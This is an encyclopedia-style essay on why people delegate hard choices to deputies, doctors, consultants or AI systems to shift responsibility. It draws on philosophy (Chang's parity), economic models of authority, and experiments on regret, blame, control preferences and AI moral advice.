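# Delegating hard choices to shift responsibility onto advisers or algorithms

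## What it means to hand over a hard choice

People often pass painful decisions to someone else. A patient may ask a doctor to pick the treatment, or a company may bring in an outsider to decide which factory should close. Delegation transfers a *decision right*, the power to settle which option goes ahead. The *delegator* gives this right away, and the *delegate*, a person or machine, receives it and makes the choice. Delegation can save time and bring in knowledge. It can also shift some of the responsibility for the outcome, and economists, psychologists and lawyers have asked how much shifts and to whom. The same question now arises when AI systems draw up plans for people to sign.

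Suppose a health official must close one of two clinics because her budget pays for only one. The larger clinic serves 8,000 patients, nearly all of whom could travel to another practice. The smaller serves 1,200, who have nowhere else to go. She can decide herself, ask her deputy to decide, hire a consultant to advise her, or approve a plan drawn up by an AI system.

### Why more information may not help

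A *hard choice* is one in which each option is better on something that matters, so any decision gives up something valued. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) adds the condition that neither option seems at least as good as the other overall, which excludes easy trade-offs. If the smaller clinic had six patients, keeping it open would still be better in one respect, but few officials would agonise over the decision.

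Some of the official's difficulty may come from missing data. A survey of bus routes could show that the 1,200 patients can reach another clinic after all. But Chang argues that ignorance does not explain the hardest cases. In her example, someone tastes a slice of apple pie and a lemon sorbet and judges that neither tastes better. If they tasted equally good, adding enough whipped cream to make the pie definitely tastier would make it better than the sorbet. Yet the taster may reasonably find that it is not. In that case, the original pie was neither better nor worse than the sorbet, nor equally good. The taster was not missing information, since nobody knows better than she does how the two taste to her.

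The same test applies to the clinics. Suppose the larger one could take another hundred patients. An official who was torn before will probably still be torn despite this improvement, which suggests that she never regarded the options as equal. Chang calls the relation between such options *parity*, meaning that they are comparable and differ in value, but neither is better.

Dessert is a convenient example for Chang because people are the final authority on their own tastes. Officials have no such authority over what is good for other people, so Chang is partly extrapolating when she moves from private tastes to public decisions. She supports this move by pointing out that people act on practical certainty rather than knowledge, so someone can be confident enough, given the stakes, that neither option is better and that the two are not equal. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*,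 reaches a similar view through Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if he could predict perfectly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, he would still have to decide how to weigh one against the other. Wang reports that most philosophers in the field agree, while a minority, the epistemicists, hold that such choices are hard only because people don't know which option is better.

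(The vocabulary here is treacherous. Wang calls the student's options "incommensurable". Chang uses that word for values that share no unit of measurement, and she denies that a missing unit makes a choice hard, since people can rank a lifetime's achievement above a slice of pie without one.)

The dispute affects what delegation can achieve. If the epistemicists are right, one clinic is better to keep, and a wiser or better-informed delegate might find out which. If Chang is right, a delegate who knows all the facts still has to weigh the larger number of patients against the greater need, and will reach an answer that is different from the official's but no more correct. Either way, someone still has to choose after all the surveys are in. A coin toss isn't a suitable way to make that choice either. Wang thinks it perfectly appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in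 Barcelona, but unfitting for the student, who is under pressure to deliberate.

### Who holds the decision right

In full delegation, an official gives her deputy the right to make a decision and cannot overrule the result. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses this strict definition. A manager who says "you decide" but keeps a veto has not delegated in this sense.

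An *adviser* recommends an option, but the person advised still makes the decision. A consultant may recommend keeping the smaller of two clinics open, for example, and the official she advises may ignore her. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research* (2024), an article on delegation by managers, describes an experiment in which 578 participants imagined being asked either to make a decision or to give advice on it. When the decision concerned layoffs, those asked to decide were less willing to help the same person again than those asked only for advice. When it concerned bonuses, the two groups did not differ in this way. Participants also thought it less fair to hand over a decision about layoffs than one about bonuses, which suggests that delegates recognise when they are being given a burden.

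Choosing from a prepared shortlist lies between taking advice and deciding alone. Wang describes a study of American liver transplants in which analysts simulated hundreds of possible allocation policies. For each policy they recorded, among other things, total deaths, how far organs travelled and how unequal access was between regions. They could then discard every policy that another policy matched or beat on all measures. Among the remaining policies, improving one measure always worsened another, and the analysts left the choice among them to policymakers. This kind of shortlist is respectable because it leaves out only options that nobody would have reason to want. But a consultant who drops a workable plan because it would be awkward to defend has made part of the hard choice herself, and the official may never learn of it.

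Finally, an *approver* is a person whose consent is needed before a recommendation or plan is carried out. The official who receives a finished closure plan, for example, can approve or reject it. Aghion and Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. The official has formal authority because nothing happens without her consent, but her real authority depends on what she knows.

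Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who proposes projects. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his interests fit hers. Her expected payoff is

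*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to become informed. Suppose the official has a one-in-five chance of mastering the file, and the author of the plan a nine-in-ten chance. She then makes the choice herself 20 per cent of the time. In 72 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.9) she approves the author's choice, and in the remaining 8 per cent neither knows enough and the model has them do nothing. Her formal authority is complete throughout.

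*Rubber-stamping* means approving recommendations without any review that could have led to refusal. In this model it is sensible for an uninformed principal, even if it sounds like negligence, because her own choice might well be worse. Overwork and urgency make it more common, as both leave her less time to learn. Rubber-stamping is sensible only if *α* is above zero. If the person proposing the plan wants something that does the principal no good at all, she gains nothing by trusting him.

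Designers of AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, use similar terms. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user, ordered from least to most machine autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (Here the consultant is the user whom the machine consults, whereas the health official's consultant is someone she hires.) The step from consultant to approver matters most here. An agent writing a report asks a consultant what a good report should contain, but it chooses a format itself and asks an approver to confirm it. Feng and colleagues think the approver's role is ideal for work with many low-stakes decisions, a description that doesn't fit closing a clinic. They list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the problems designers have yet to solve. A later survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026),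 includes the five roles among its definitions.

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, draws a simpler distinction between machines that aid human decisions and machines that substitute for them. This distinction is hard to apply when an official may only abort a machine's output. Two opposite tendencies can distort the official's judgement of that output. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what a machine produces without enough checking. *Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to let an algorithm decide, even when it performs at least as well as a person.

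### Felt responsibility, blame, punishment and liability

The word "responsible" has several senses, and a person can be responsible in one sense but not another. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, and *Hart on Responsibility* lists the four senses he distinguished: role, causal, liability and capacity. The health official has a role responsibility for the care of her region. If her deputy picks the clinic to close, his choice is a cause of the closure. Liability concerns who may have to answer for it in law, and capacity concerns whether someone can understand and control what he does. People ordinarily assume that a deputy has this capacity and that a spreadsheet doesn't.

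*Felt responsibility* is how far a person regards an outcome as her own doing. According to the marketing researchers Steffel and Williams in *Delegating Decisions*, people are disappointed whenever a choice turns out badly, whoever made it, but they feel regret when they bear responsibility for the result. *Anticipated regret* is the expectation of feeling at fault for choosing the worse option, and it can trouble a person before she chooses.

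*Blame* is other people's judgement that someone is at fault for a bad outcome. Experimenters measure it with ratings, or by letting participants pay to reduce someone else's earnings. *Punishment* is the penalty. The public may blame an official it cannot punish, and a minister may dismiss an official he thinks is blameless. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay or be penalised for a harm, under rules that may not match anyone's feelings.

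Suppose the deputy closes the smaller clinic and a patient dies on the longer journey to hospital. The official may feel less guilty than if she had made the choice herself, and the local newspaper may blame the deputy, but a court may still find the authority she works for liable. An official who signed a machine's plan could instead take the blame for the system's failure despite having had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person in this position.

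Public bodies in England have rules that separate responsibility for carrying out a function from accountability, the duty to answer for it. Integrated care boards, which plan health services for their areas, may delegate many of their functions. In an answer to Parliament in April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Integrated Care Boards* (2026), the health minister Karin Smyth said that a board can delegate responsibility for carrying out a function but remains accountable for it. NHS England's *Scheme of Delegation* applies the same principle to its own board and adds that the board therefore needs information about how others are using the powers it has delegated. Under NHS England's *Arrangements for delegation and joint exercise of statutory functions*, health bodies may act alone, delegate to certain other public bodies or decide jointly with them, but they cannot delegate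 their functions to private or voluntary organisations. An official bound by these rules could let a consulting firm or a software company advise her or draft her plan, but she could not make either the formal decision-maker, however closely she followed its proposals.

### Reasons to delegate

Most delegation has ordinary motives. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, begin with the reasons economists usually give: the delegate may have more time, better information or more suitable skills. Delegation can also serve as a commitment, as when an official who knows she would give in to protest hands the matter to someone who would not. It can also strengthen incentives, since a deputy who cannot be overruled has more reason to study the case. Steffel and Williams add that people may delegate to avoid the effort of choosing, but they note that people often prefer to make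 their own choices even when choosing is unpleasant.

People also delegate to avoid blame, and this motive can be hard to separate from the others. Bartling and Fischbacher quote the advertising of a firm that supplies temporary executives to companies in trouble. These executives bring experience the company lacks, and the firm points out that they can also make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership arrives "untainted" by resentment. A company that hires one may want the experience, the scapegoat or both, and an outsider cannot tell which from the contract alone. Bartling and Fischbacher therefore used a laboratory game in which the delegate had no advantage in skill or information and other players could punish whoever they held at fault.

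The idea dates back at least to *The Prince*, published in 1532, in which Machiavelli advises rulers to leave "affairs of reproach" to others and grant favours themselves. His example, in a chapter on how to avoid hatred, is the French parliament. As he tells it, the founder of the kingdom wanted to restrain the nobles and protect the people, but a king who favoured either side would anger the other. So he set up an arbiter to restrain the nobles and take the people's side, and none of the resentment fell on the king. Machiavelli thought this way of avoiding blame was prudent for the kingdom as well as safe for the king.

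His advice to keep the favours has some experimental support too. In *Receiving Credit* (Argenton, Potters and Yang, 2022), participants could reward one another in a similar game, and those who made a fair decision themselves earned larger rewards than those whose delegate made it. Delegating therefore means giving up some credit when a decision would earn it, though the official with two clinics and money for one has little credit to lose.

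## Why people give away choices they find painful

People delegate hard choices even when there may be no better answer for someone else to find. Steffel and Williams explain this by anticipated regret. If an official must close one of two clinics and neither option is clearly better, she cannot be confident of choosing well, and she can imagine later wishing she had closed the other one. Regret, unlike disappointment, depends on being responsible, so she can expect to feel less of it if her deputy decides. Delegating also settles the matter, while postponing the decision would not.

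Delegating may not spare a person from self-blame, because she has still decided to delegate and could blame herself for that. Steffel and Williams tested this in a pilot study. They had 196 online participants rank 14 ice cream flavours, then told them that only their fourth and fifth favourites were available. Participants imagined disliking the flavour they got, once after picking it themselves and once after asking Jenny, the server, to pick for them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own responsibility at 5.91 on average when they had picked and 4.52 when Jenny had. Their average rating of Jenny's responsibility rose from 1.69 to 3.27. Her gain is close to their loss, so they seem to have transferred some of their responsibility to her. Even when Jenny picked, though, they held themselves more responsible than her.

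### Delegation rises with difficulty

If the account is right, people should delegate more as choices get harder. Steffel and Williams offered 366 students a free pair of earphones, which the students could choose themselves or leave to the experimenter. Only 11 per cent delegated when the options were silver earbuds and black over-the-head headphones, an easy choice for most people, compared with 28 per cent when the options were silver and grey earbuds. In a test with jelly beans, 17 per cent delegated when there were five flavours and 28 per cent when there were 25, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

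In an experiment by Steffel and Williams, 296 students imagined having a neck injury after a car accident. Surgery might leave them with lasting pain, and refusing it might lead to paralysis. Among students who read about these options in plain language, 20 per cent asked the doctor to choose for them, compared with 38 per cent of those who read medical jargon. The jargon may have made the choice feel more difficult, but patients who cannot follow a description also have good reason to defer to someone who can. The pattern was the same among students who could afterwards recall all the details correctly, at 14 and 38 per cent. Misunderstanding alone therefore doesn't explain the result, although the jargon may still have reminded these students how much more the doctor knew.

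In the experiment closest to a hard choice in the sense used here, 815 participants compared candidates for a new family doctor on office hours, waiting time and home visits. In the easy version, one doctor had both better hours and shorter waits, and 29 per cent of participants asked their current doctor to choose. In the difficult version, one candidate had better hours and the other had shorter waits, and 44 per cent asked their current doctor to choose. In all four experiments, most participants made the choice themselves, even when it was difficult.

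In Steffel and Williams's experiments, only the choices involving earphones and jelly beans were real. The researchers also cite some earlier evidence from outside the laboratory, including surveys in which patients who feared making the wrong decision were more likely to want their doctors to decide. But this correlation doesn't establish that the fear caused the preference. No one seems to have published a direct replication of the experiments.

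### Effort, expertise and disappointment

People might also delegate to avoid the effort of thinking. If so, they should be more willing to delegate when little depends on the result. Steffel and Williams tested this in the experiment about doctors by letting some participants switch doctors later at no cost, while others had to stay for a year or pay a fee. Difficulty raised delegation in both groups, from 28 to 48 per cent among those free to switch and from 29 to 41 per cent among the others, and importance made no reliable difference. But the test was weak because the two groups saw the decision as similarly important. Those who could switch freely rated its importance at 4.56 out of 7, and the others rated it at 4.93, so a real effect of importance could easily have gone undetected.

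More recent work suggests that effort does matter. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025), in *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, gave participants 16 investment problems with real payoffs. In each one, participants could pay 25 cents to have their own choice carried out or accept the choice of a stranger, whom the experimenters had picked for making the most common decisions. Participants who had already worked through the problems, and whose earlier choices would stand if they kept control, gave it up 31 per cent of the time. Those who were new to the problems, and had to make a choice to keep control, gave it up 55 per cent of the time. A third group, who had chosen before but had to choose again to keep control, gave it up 46 per cent of the time.

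Having to choose afresh might also renew a person's sense of responsibility, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of effort. A follow-up with 365 people comes closer to doing so. Some of them had to name the investment they would pick in every problem, including those they left to Pat, so delegating saved them no thinking. They delegated 43 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent when delegating did save thinking. Effort therefore explains part of the wish to delegate, but many people delegated even when the only thing they were sure to save was the 25-cent fee.

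People who delegate may want someone who knows more to choose for them. Steffel and Williams asked 403 people to imagine choosing between two foreign films, with a friend who offered to pick for them. When the friend had seen both films, 57 per cent delegated an easy choice and 79 per cent a difficult one. When the friend had seen neither, the figures were 30 and 54 per cent. Difficulty raised delegation by about the same amount in both cases, as one would expect if people delegate partly to pass on responsibility. But the friend's knowledge mattered at least as much. In a separate check, people rated even the friend who had seen neither film at 3.75 out of 7 for relevant expertise, so they still credited this friend with some knowledge.

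The remaining explanation is disappointment: people may delegate because they dread a bad outcome, whoever causes it. To separate this from regret, Steffel and Williams repeated the ice cream scenario with 823 participants. Everyone rated how much they would prefer to leave the choice to Jenny, then answered questions about how they might feel if they chose badly. The questions about regret included whether they would want to kick themselves, and those about disappointment included whether they would feel powerless to get a good flavour. In their analysis, people who found the choice difficult expected more regret, and those who expected more regret were keener to delegate. Disappointment had no such direct link to delegation, although it contributed by adding to regret.

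This is the main evidence that regret is the mechanism, and it is thin. The part of difficulty's effect that ran through regret alone was tiny (95 per cent confidence interval 0.003 to 0.04), and the part that bypassed both emotions was much larger (0.18 to 0.41). Difficulty therefore made people want to delegate mostly for reasons that the questions about regret did not capture. Participants also answered those questions after stating their preference, so some may have reported feelings that fitted it. Anticipated regret probably contributes to delegation, but on these figures its role is minor.

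### Delegating or walking away

People can escape a choice by delegating it, putting it off, staying with what they have or refusing to choose. The alternatives to delegating have a drawback, because a shopper who walks away from two good options leaves with neither. Steffel and Williams let 590 participants choose between two ice cream flavours, delegate the choice or have no ice cream. Making the choice harder raised the share who delegated from 32 to 42 per cent, but had no effect on the share who had none, which stayed at about 5 per cent. Participants were more likely to have none when they disliked the flavours: 9 per cent did so when they had ranked both low, compared with 1 per cent when both were appealing.

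A final experiment tested whether being able to delegate makes people less likely to leave without buying. In it, 132 students imagined visiting a tea shop. Without a salesperson, 64 per cent bought something when the shop stocked six teas, but only 37 per cent did when it stocked 30. When a salesperson could choose for them, 61 per cent bought from the small selection and 86 per cent from the large one. Unlike the shoppers, the official with the clinics cannot avoid a closure by refusing to choose, because her budget forces one and the accountants would decide instead.

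Painful decisions are often choices between bad options, but in the ice cream experiments difficulty reliably increased delegation only when both flavours were appealing. When both were poor, difficulty made little difference, and the gap between hard and easy choices was only 0.11 points on the seven-point scale of preference for delegating. This result is awkward for the theory. One possible reason for it is that the hard and easy choices differed less in difficulty when the flavours were poor. Another is that the participants were choosing only for themselves.

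### Choosing for other people

Steffel and Williams had earlier published experiments with Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham on choosing for others. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes one in which participants imagined that either they or their boss needed a hotel for a business trip. They could book it themselves or leave the choice to an office manager. They were more likely to delegate when the room was for the boss, and the difference was larger when the options were unappealing two-star hotels than when they were luxurious five-star ones. Across several settings, including business decisions and restaurant meals, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it was for someone else.

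Another version of the study tested whether fear of the boss alone could explain this. Some participants learned that the boss would never find out who had made the booking. They delegated less than those whose boss would know, so blame played a part, but they still delegated more than participants who were booking for themselves. Steffel concludes in *With great power, comes great responsibility* that the prospect of feeling responsible for someone else's bad outcome is enough to make many people delegate. Blame becomes a stronger motive when those affected can act on it. In a game with real punishments, Bartling and Fischbacher found that shifting responsibility can be a powerful reason to give up the right to decide.

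Participants in the same research generally preferred to delegate to an expert, but when the options were unappealing they would hand the choice to anyone who could take responsibility for it, whether or not that person knew anything useful. They were less willing to delegate if they would remain officially responsible for the result. They also avoided delegating to people of lower status, even when the subordinate would be officially responsible, because they expected to be blamed anyway.

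Participants choosing for someone else were no more inclined than those choosing for themselves to avoid the choice in other ways, such as flipping a coin or putting the decision off, which would not have relieved them of responsibility. This is better evidence for the account than the measurements of regret, because flipping a coin takes even less effort than briefing a colleague, so people who only wanted to avoid thinking should have been happy with it. However, Dykstra and colleagues found that people will sometimes let chance decide. When a random draw replaced Pat, participants gave up control 21 per cent of the time if their earlier choice would otherwise stand and 36 per cent of the time if they had to choose afresh. Their investments affected nobody else, which may be why they had less need for someone to take responsibility.

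These findings suggest that the official would gain little by handing the decision about the clinics to her deputy, because he ranks below her and she would expect the public to hold her responsible whatever he decided. A more senior colleague or an independent panel would appeal to her more, even if the deputy knew the clinics better. Under the English rules on accountability, she might be reluctant to delegate at all. Steffel thinks that reminding leaders of their ultimate responsibility could encourage them to face difficult decisions. But it could also do harm, because managers who expect to be blamed either way may keep decisions that their staff are better placed to make.

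### Responsibility and confidence

Economists and neuroscientists have studied the same reluctance as *responsibility aversion*. In *Computational and neurobiological foundations of leadership decisions* (2018), Micah Edelson and colleagues define it as being less willing to make decisions when other people's welfare is at stake, and describe it as widespread. In their account, people require more certainty to decide for others than for themselves. The University of Zurich reported that this shift was especially strong in the people most averse to responsibility.

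Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026), in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, have since found that people also feel less certain when others depend on them. Their participants judged which of two circles contained more dots. A correct answer sometimes earned money for the participant alone and sometimes for all four members of a group. After each answer, participants rated their confidence under a payment rule that rewarded honest ratings. They were just as accurate when answering for the group, but less confident. The difference remained when they had more time, and when feedback showed them that they performed equally well in both conditions.

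Deciding for a group of four also quadrupled the money at stake. To check whether this explained the loss of confidence, Bao and colleagues had participants play only for themselves, for either 15 or 60 points. The larger sum made them slower but no less confident. About 400 volunteers took part in the research, according to the Zurich Center for Neuroeconomics' *Deciding for others makes us less confident*.

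A loss of confidence can lead people to delegate even if they aren't thinking about regret. In another task, participants could pass the question to a panel of experts that they knew was right either 70 or 90 per cent of the time. Someone who only wants the correct answer should delegate whenever the experts' accuracy exceeds her confidence in her own judgement. If she is 92 per cent sure when playing for herself and 88 per cent sure when playing for the group, she should keep the first decision and pass the second to the 90 per cent panel, but she should not use the 70 per cent panel in either case. Participants delegated more often to the better panel when the group's money was at stake, and their use of the weaker panel did not change. In the researchers' model, the drop in confidence alone was enough to produce the increase.

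Participants in the dots task were choosier about delegates than those in the hotel experiments, who would pass a bad choice to almost anyone able to take responsibility for it. This may be because the dots task has a right answer, which a good expert will usually know. If Chang is right, the choice between the clinics has no such answer. The official may well underrate her judgement on matters of fact, such as how many patients could travel, and pass those questions to someone she trusts more. But her reluctance to weigh one group of patients against another is harder to explain by a lack of confidence in finding the right answer, and seems more likely to come from regret or blame.

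### The value of deciding for oneself

However, there is a good deal of evidence that people like to be in charge. Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham themselves say that people "fiercely defend their ability to make decisions", as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Delegation dilemma* (2016). Even in the dots task, most participants leaned towards deciding for themselves and kept more decisions than their confidence ratings justified.

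Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured how much money people would give up to keep control. Participants could bet either on answering a quiz question correctly themselves or on a partner answering a different one. The experimenters separately asked them how likely each of these was. If participants had cared only about money, their estimates imply that they would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of decisions. They did so in 64.9 per cent, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to stay in control. Because the calculation uses participants' own estimates, simple overconfidence cannot account for the difference. An earlier version of the paper also compared participants with people whose estimates were accurate. On that measure, participants chose control 20 per cent too often. Overconfidence explained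 some of the excess, but 34 per cent of it could be explained only by a taste for control.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz also found, in work published the same year, that people value decision rights for more than the money they bring. Other experimenters have found that people will pay to control their losses as well as their gains, so the prospect of a bad outcome doesn't by itself make them give up control. *The Delegation of Decision Rights* (2016) similarly reports an experiment in which superiors delegated less often than economic theory predicts.

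The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different kinds of decision. A quiz player who bets on her own knowledge risks only her own money. The wish for control should outweigh the wish to be rid of the decision in cases like hers, and also when the only available delegate is a subordinate who cannot take the blame. The wish to be rid of a decision should be stronger when someone else will suffer from it, all the options are bad, and a person of sufficient standing is willing to make it. The official's choice meets the first two conditions, and a minister or an independent panel could meet the third. This is a prediction, because the experiments on control and those on delegation differ too much to compare directly.

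It also matters whether people give up a decision or have it taken from them. Steffel and Williams discuss earlier research by Simona Botti and colleagues, in which experimenters assigned some people to let someone else choose. These people said they would rather have chosen for themselves, even when the decision had tragic consequences and even when they were happier with the result of someone else's choice. They had no say in who would decide, whereas the participants who asked Jenny to pick their ice cream did so freely. People may therefore want the right to decide without wanting to use it. An official who would resent a minister for taking the clinics decision out of her hands might be relieved if he offered to make it for her.

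## Why people prefer advisers who choose for them

Many people who want help with a hard choice ask for advice instead of giving the decision away. A doctor can explain two treatments and leave the patient to choose, or also say which one she would pick. American medicine increasingly favours leaving the choice to the patient, on the principle that a doctor's preference might sway a decision that belongs to the patient. Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig (2020), in *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life*, found that patients tend to think less of doctors who leave the choice to them.

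### Advisers who decline to recommend

In the first experiment by Kassirer and colleagues, 196 people in Chicago's parks imagined choosing between two medical procedures with different risks and asking a doctor what to do. In one version the doctor told them the choice was theirs, and in the other she recommended one of the procedures, which the experimenters had picked at random. The researchers call the recommendation "paternalistic", though only mildly so, since the patient can ignore it. On seven-point scales, participants rated the doctor who recommended a procedure as more helpful (4.58 against 4.04) and more competent (5.08 against 4.68), and they were more willing to go back to her. They rated the two doctors as equally ethical.

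The preference also held when participants read about both kinds of doctor and had to pick one, with 67.5 per cent picking the doctor who made a recommendation. Most of those who read about only one doctor would have accepted that doctor, whether the doctor recommended a procedure (89 per cent) or didn't (78 per cent).

The gap in ratings remained when the researchers removed the participants' question from the scenario, so participants weren't marking Dr Kinsel down simply because she ignored it. To test whether she had also seemed lazy, Kassirer and colleagues had some advisers go through similar past cases with the participant and describe what other people had chosen. This extra guidance raised helpfulness ratings from 4.31 to 5.25 for advisers who then left the choice open, and from 5.07 to 5.63 for those who then made a recommendation. People still preferred a recommendation, but they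 valued the guidance at least as much, rating advisers who explained a lot and recommended nothing slightly higher than those who recommended an option with little explanation.

All of these choices were imaginary, but in the last experiment 805 participants entered one of two real raffles after hearing from a fictitious expert. On average, they rated the expert no better for recommending a raffle than for leaving the choice to them. Only participants who found the choice difficult preferred a recommendation, and some of those with a clear favourite preferred the expert who didn't give one. The researchers measured difficulty instead of varying it, so the people who felt torn may have differed in other ways too. Still, the result fits Steffel and Williams's finding that people delegate more when a choice is hard.

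About half of the 127 physicians whom Kassirer and colleagues surveyed thought patients would prefer a doctor who kept her opinion to herself. By contrast, 34 of 38 financial advisers expected a recommendation to seem more helpful, perhaps because they knew their clients better or were just more confident. Judging by their other answers, the physicians may have been thinking more about lawsuits and the danger of overriding a patient's preferences than about how helpful they would seem.

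### Parents and doctors

Participants in these experiments always kept the right to decide, so their ratings show that people want a recommendation, but not whether they want the doctor to decide for them. People who do want the doctor to decide may not feel any better afterwards.

Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009), in *Tragic Choices*, studied how people feel after the decision by analysing interviews with 19 parents or couples whose newborn babies had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. The parents had made the decision in the nine American cases, and the doctors had made it in the ten French cases. Several American parents blamed themselves. One mother said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and most seemed to be coping better with their grief than the American parents. Most of the American parents were glad to have taken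 part but wished they had not had to choose. Some of the French parents welcomed the doctors' decision but also resented being excluded from it. Parents in both countries wanted full information.

The comparison has weaknesses, which Botti and colleagues acknowledge. American parents faced more frequent changes of medical staff, French doctors said less about the alternatives, and trust in doctors may differ between the two countries. The American parents also had less power than they believed, because doctors often offered to withdraw treatment only when the baby was already likely to die.

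The researchers therefore turned to experiments, in which they could keep everything else the same. They asked 177 students at Cornell University to imagine being the parents of Julie, a premature baby with a brain haemorrhage. If treatment stopped, she would die. If it continued, she had a 40 per cent chance of dying and a 60 per cent chance of surviving with severe disabilities. Some students made the decision themselves, and 71 per cent of them chose to stop treatment. Others read that the doctors had explained both options and that the doctors then decided to stop treatment.

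Among students who read that Julie died, those who had chosen to stop treatment themselves felt worse than those whose doctors had chosen (7.35 against 6.61 on a nine-point scale of negative emotion). They were also more confident that the decision was the best one (6.77 against 5.59). Their distress therefore did not come from doubt about the decision, so an adviser may struggle to comfort people like them with better evidence. A third group read that the doctors had stopped treatment without mentioning the alternative. These students felt as bad as the ones who had chosen (7.53), so withholding information did not protect them.

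Botti and colleagues asked students who had to decide how much they liked having to do so, and the average answer was 1.60 out of 9. But when asked how much they would rather the doctors had decided, the same students averaged only 2.74. Students whose doctors had decided quite liked not having to decide (6.54), and moderately wished they had made the decision themselves (4.76). People could therefore look eager or reluctant to decide, depending on the survey question.

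In a further experiment, the doctors told some students that, in their opinion, the only option was to stop treatment. Without this remark, the students who chose felt worse than those whose doctors chose (7.42 against 6.40). With it, the two groups felt about the same (6.81 and 6.89). Botti and colleagues think the remark helped by making choosers feel less like the cause of the death. They may be right, but nearly half of the gap closed because the students whose doctors chose felt worse when they heard the remark, which this explanation doesn't cover.

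Later research with bereaved parents mostly supports the idea that people want to be involved without having the final say. *Bereaved parents' perspectives on their child's end-of-life care*, a Swiss study, reports that parents of newborns all wanted to take part in discussions about withdrawing life support but did not want to make the decision. *Living with a Crucial Decision*, a French study, describes interviews with parents three years after their baby's death. Of 55 parents who remembered a decision, 31 said they had shared it with the doctors, 18 said the doctors had made it and six said they had made it themselves. Those who said the doctors had decided mostly felt positive about this, and some were relieved.

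One French hospital team tries to give parents a part in the decision without direct responsibility for it. *Context of a neonatal death affects parental perception of end-of-life care* explains that the doctors decide first and then ask the parents whether they approve. This makes the parents approvers, in the sense used here, but some later remembered the doctors asking them to decide. Parents who had expressed agreement at the hospital were more anxious five months after the death, although agreement expressed at three months showed no such link. The same article cites research in which most parents could live well with a decision they had made, so the guilt that Botti and colleagues recorded is far from universal.

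### What advice does to responsibility

Taking advice may make people feel that they share responsibility for a decision. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave people different amounts of training in a task that involved judgements of varying importance, then stopped giving them feedback and offered them advice. Participants took more advice from people with more experience than themselves, which makes sense if they wanted to be accurate. But even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, and Harvey and Fischer concluded that they were sharing responsibility when a mistake would have serious consequences.

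A simpler explanation is that people want an accurate answer. They have more reason to check their answer when an error would be more serious, and a second opinion can help even if it comes from someone less skilled. Consulting a novice about an important judgement may therefore be prudent. The official's case makes it easier to distinguish this motive from a wish to shift responsibility. If she already knows which clinic she will close and still pays a consultant to agree with her, she is probably not seeking accuracy.

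It is less clear whether advisers accept the share of responsibility that others want to give them. *When advisors do not know what is best for advisees* reports an experiment with 118 people in which advisers who were unsure what would suit the other person were less motivated to influence the choice or to help at all. They felt as responsible as advisers who were sure. Advisers are probably often unsure about hard choices, so people who most want a recommendation may be asking advisers who are less inclined to give one.

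Advisers may also escape blame when things go badly. In the raffle experiment, participants could revise their ratings of the expert, and the wage they paid, after learning what they had won or lost. Winning or losing made no reliable difference to either. But the most anyone could lose was 12 cents, and everyone knew that the prizes depended on luck, so this is weak evidence about how patients judge their advisers after an operation fails.

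According to *Individuals Adjust Their Degree of Advice Taking to Impress Others*, advisers tend to think better of people who take their advice, but onlookers may think those people less able. For example, an official who follows her consultant's advice may please the consultant but seem less capable to her colleagues.

### Asking an AI system

AI assistants give advice at any hour, and people ask them about their lives as well as their work. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. About 6 per cent asked for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or leave a relationship, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. More than half of these requests concerned health or careers, and 12 per cent concerned relationships.

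Yet people say they distrust moral advice from machines. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) report four experiments with 2,604 participants. In the first, about a thousand people in Britain read dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save others, along with advice from either a human or an AI adviser. The University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* reports that participants overall trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, even when the advice was identical. They also distrusted both human and AI advisers who gave utilitarian advice, which favours whatever does the most good overall, and they expected AI to give such advice.

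Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser. This worry is reasonable because two advisers can reach the same answer for different reasons, so one agreement should not reassure someone who suspects that a machine has different values.

But AI advice may influence people even when they distrust it. Myers and Everett describe an earlier experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl in which participants judged whether it is acceptable to push one man off a footbridge to save five others. Advice written by ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, shifted their answers whether it was labeled as coming from ChatGPT or from a human adviser. Participants in these experiments also had not asked for help. People who take a personal dilemma to an AI system have chosen their adviser, and presumably trust it more than the average participant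 did.

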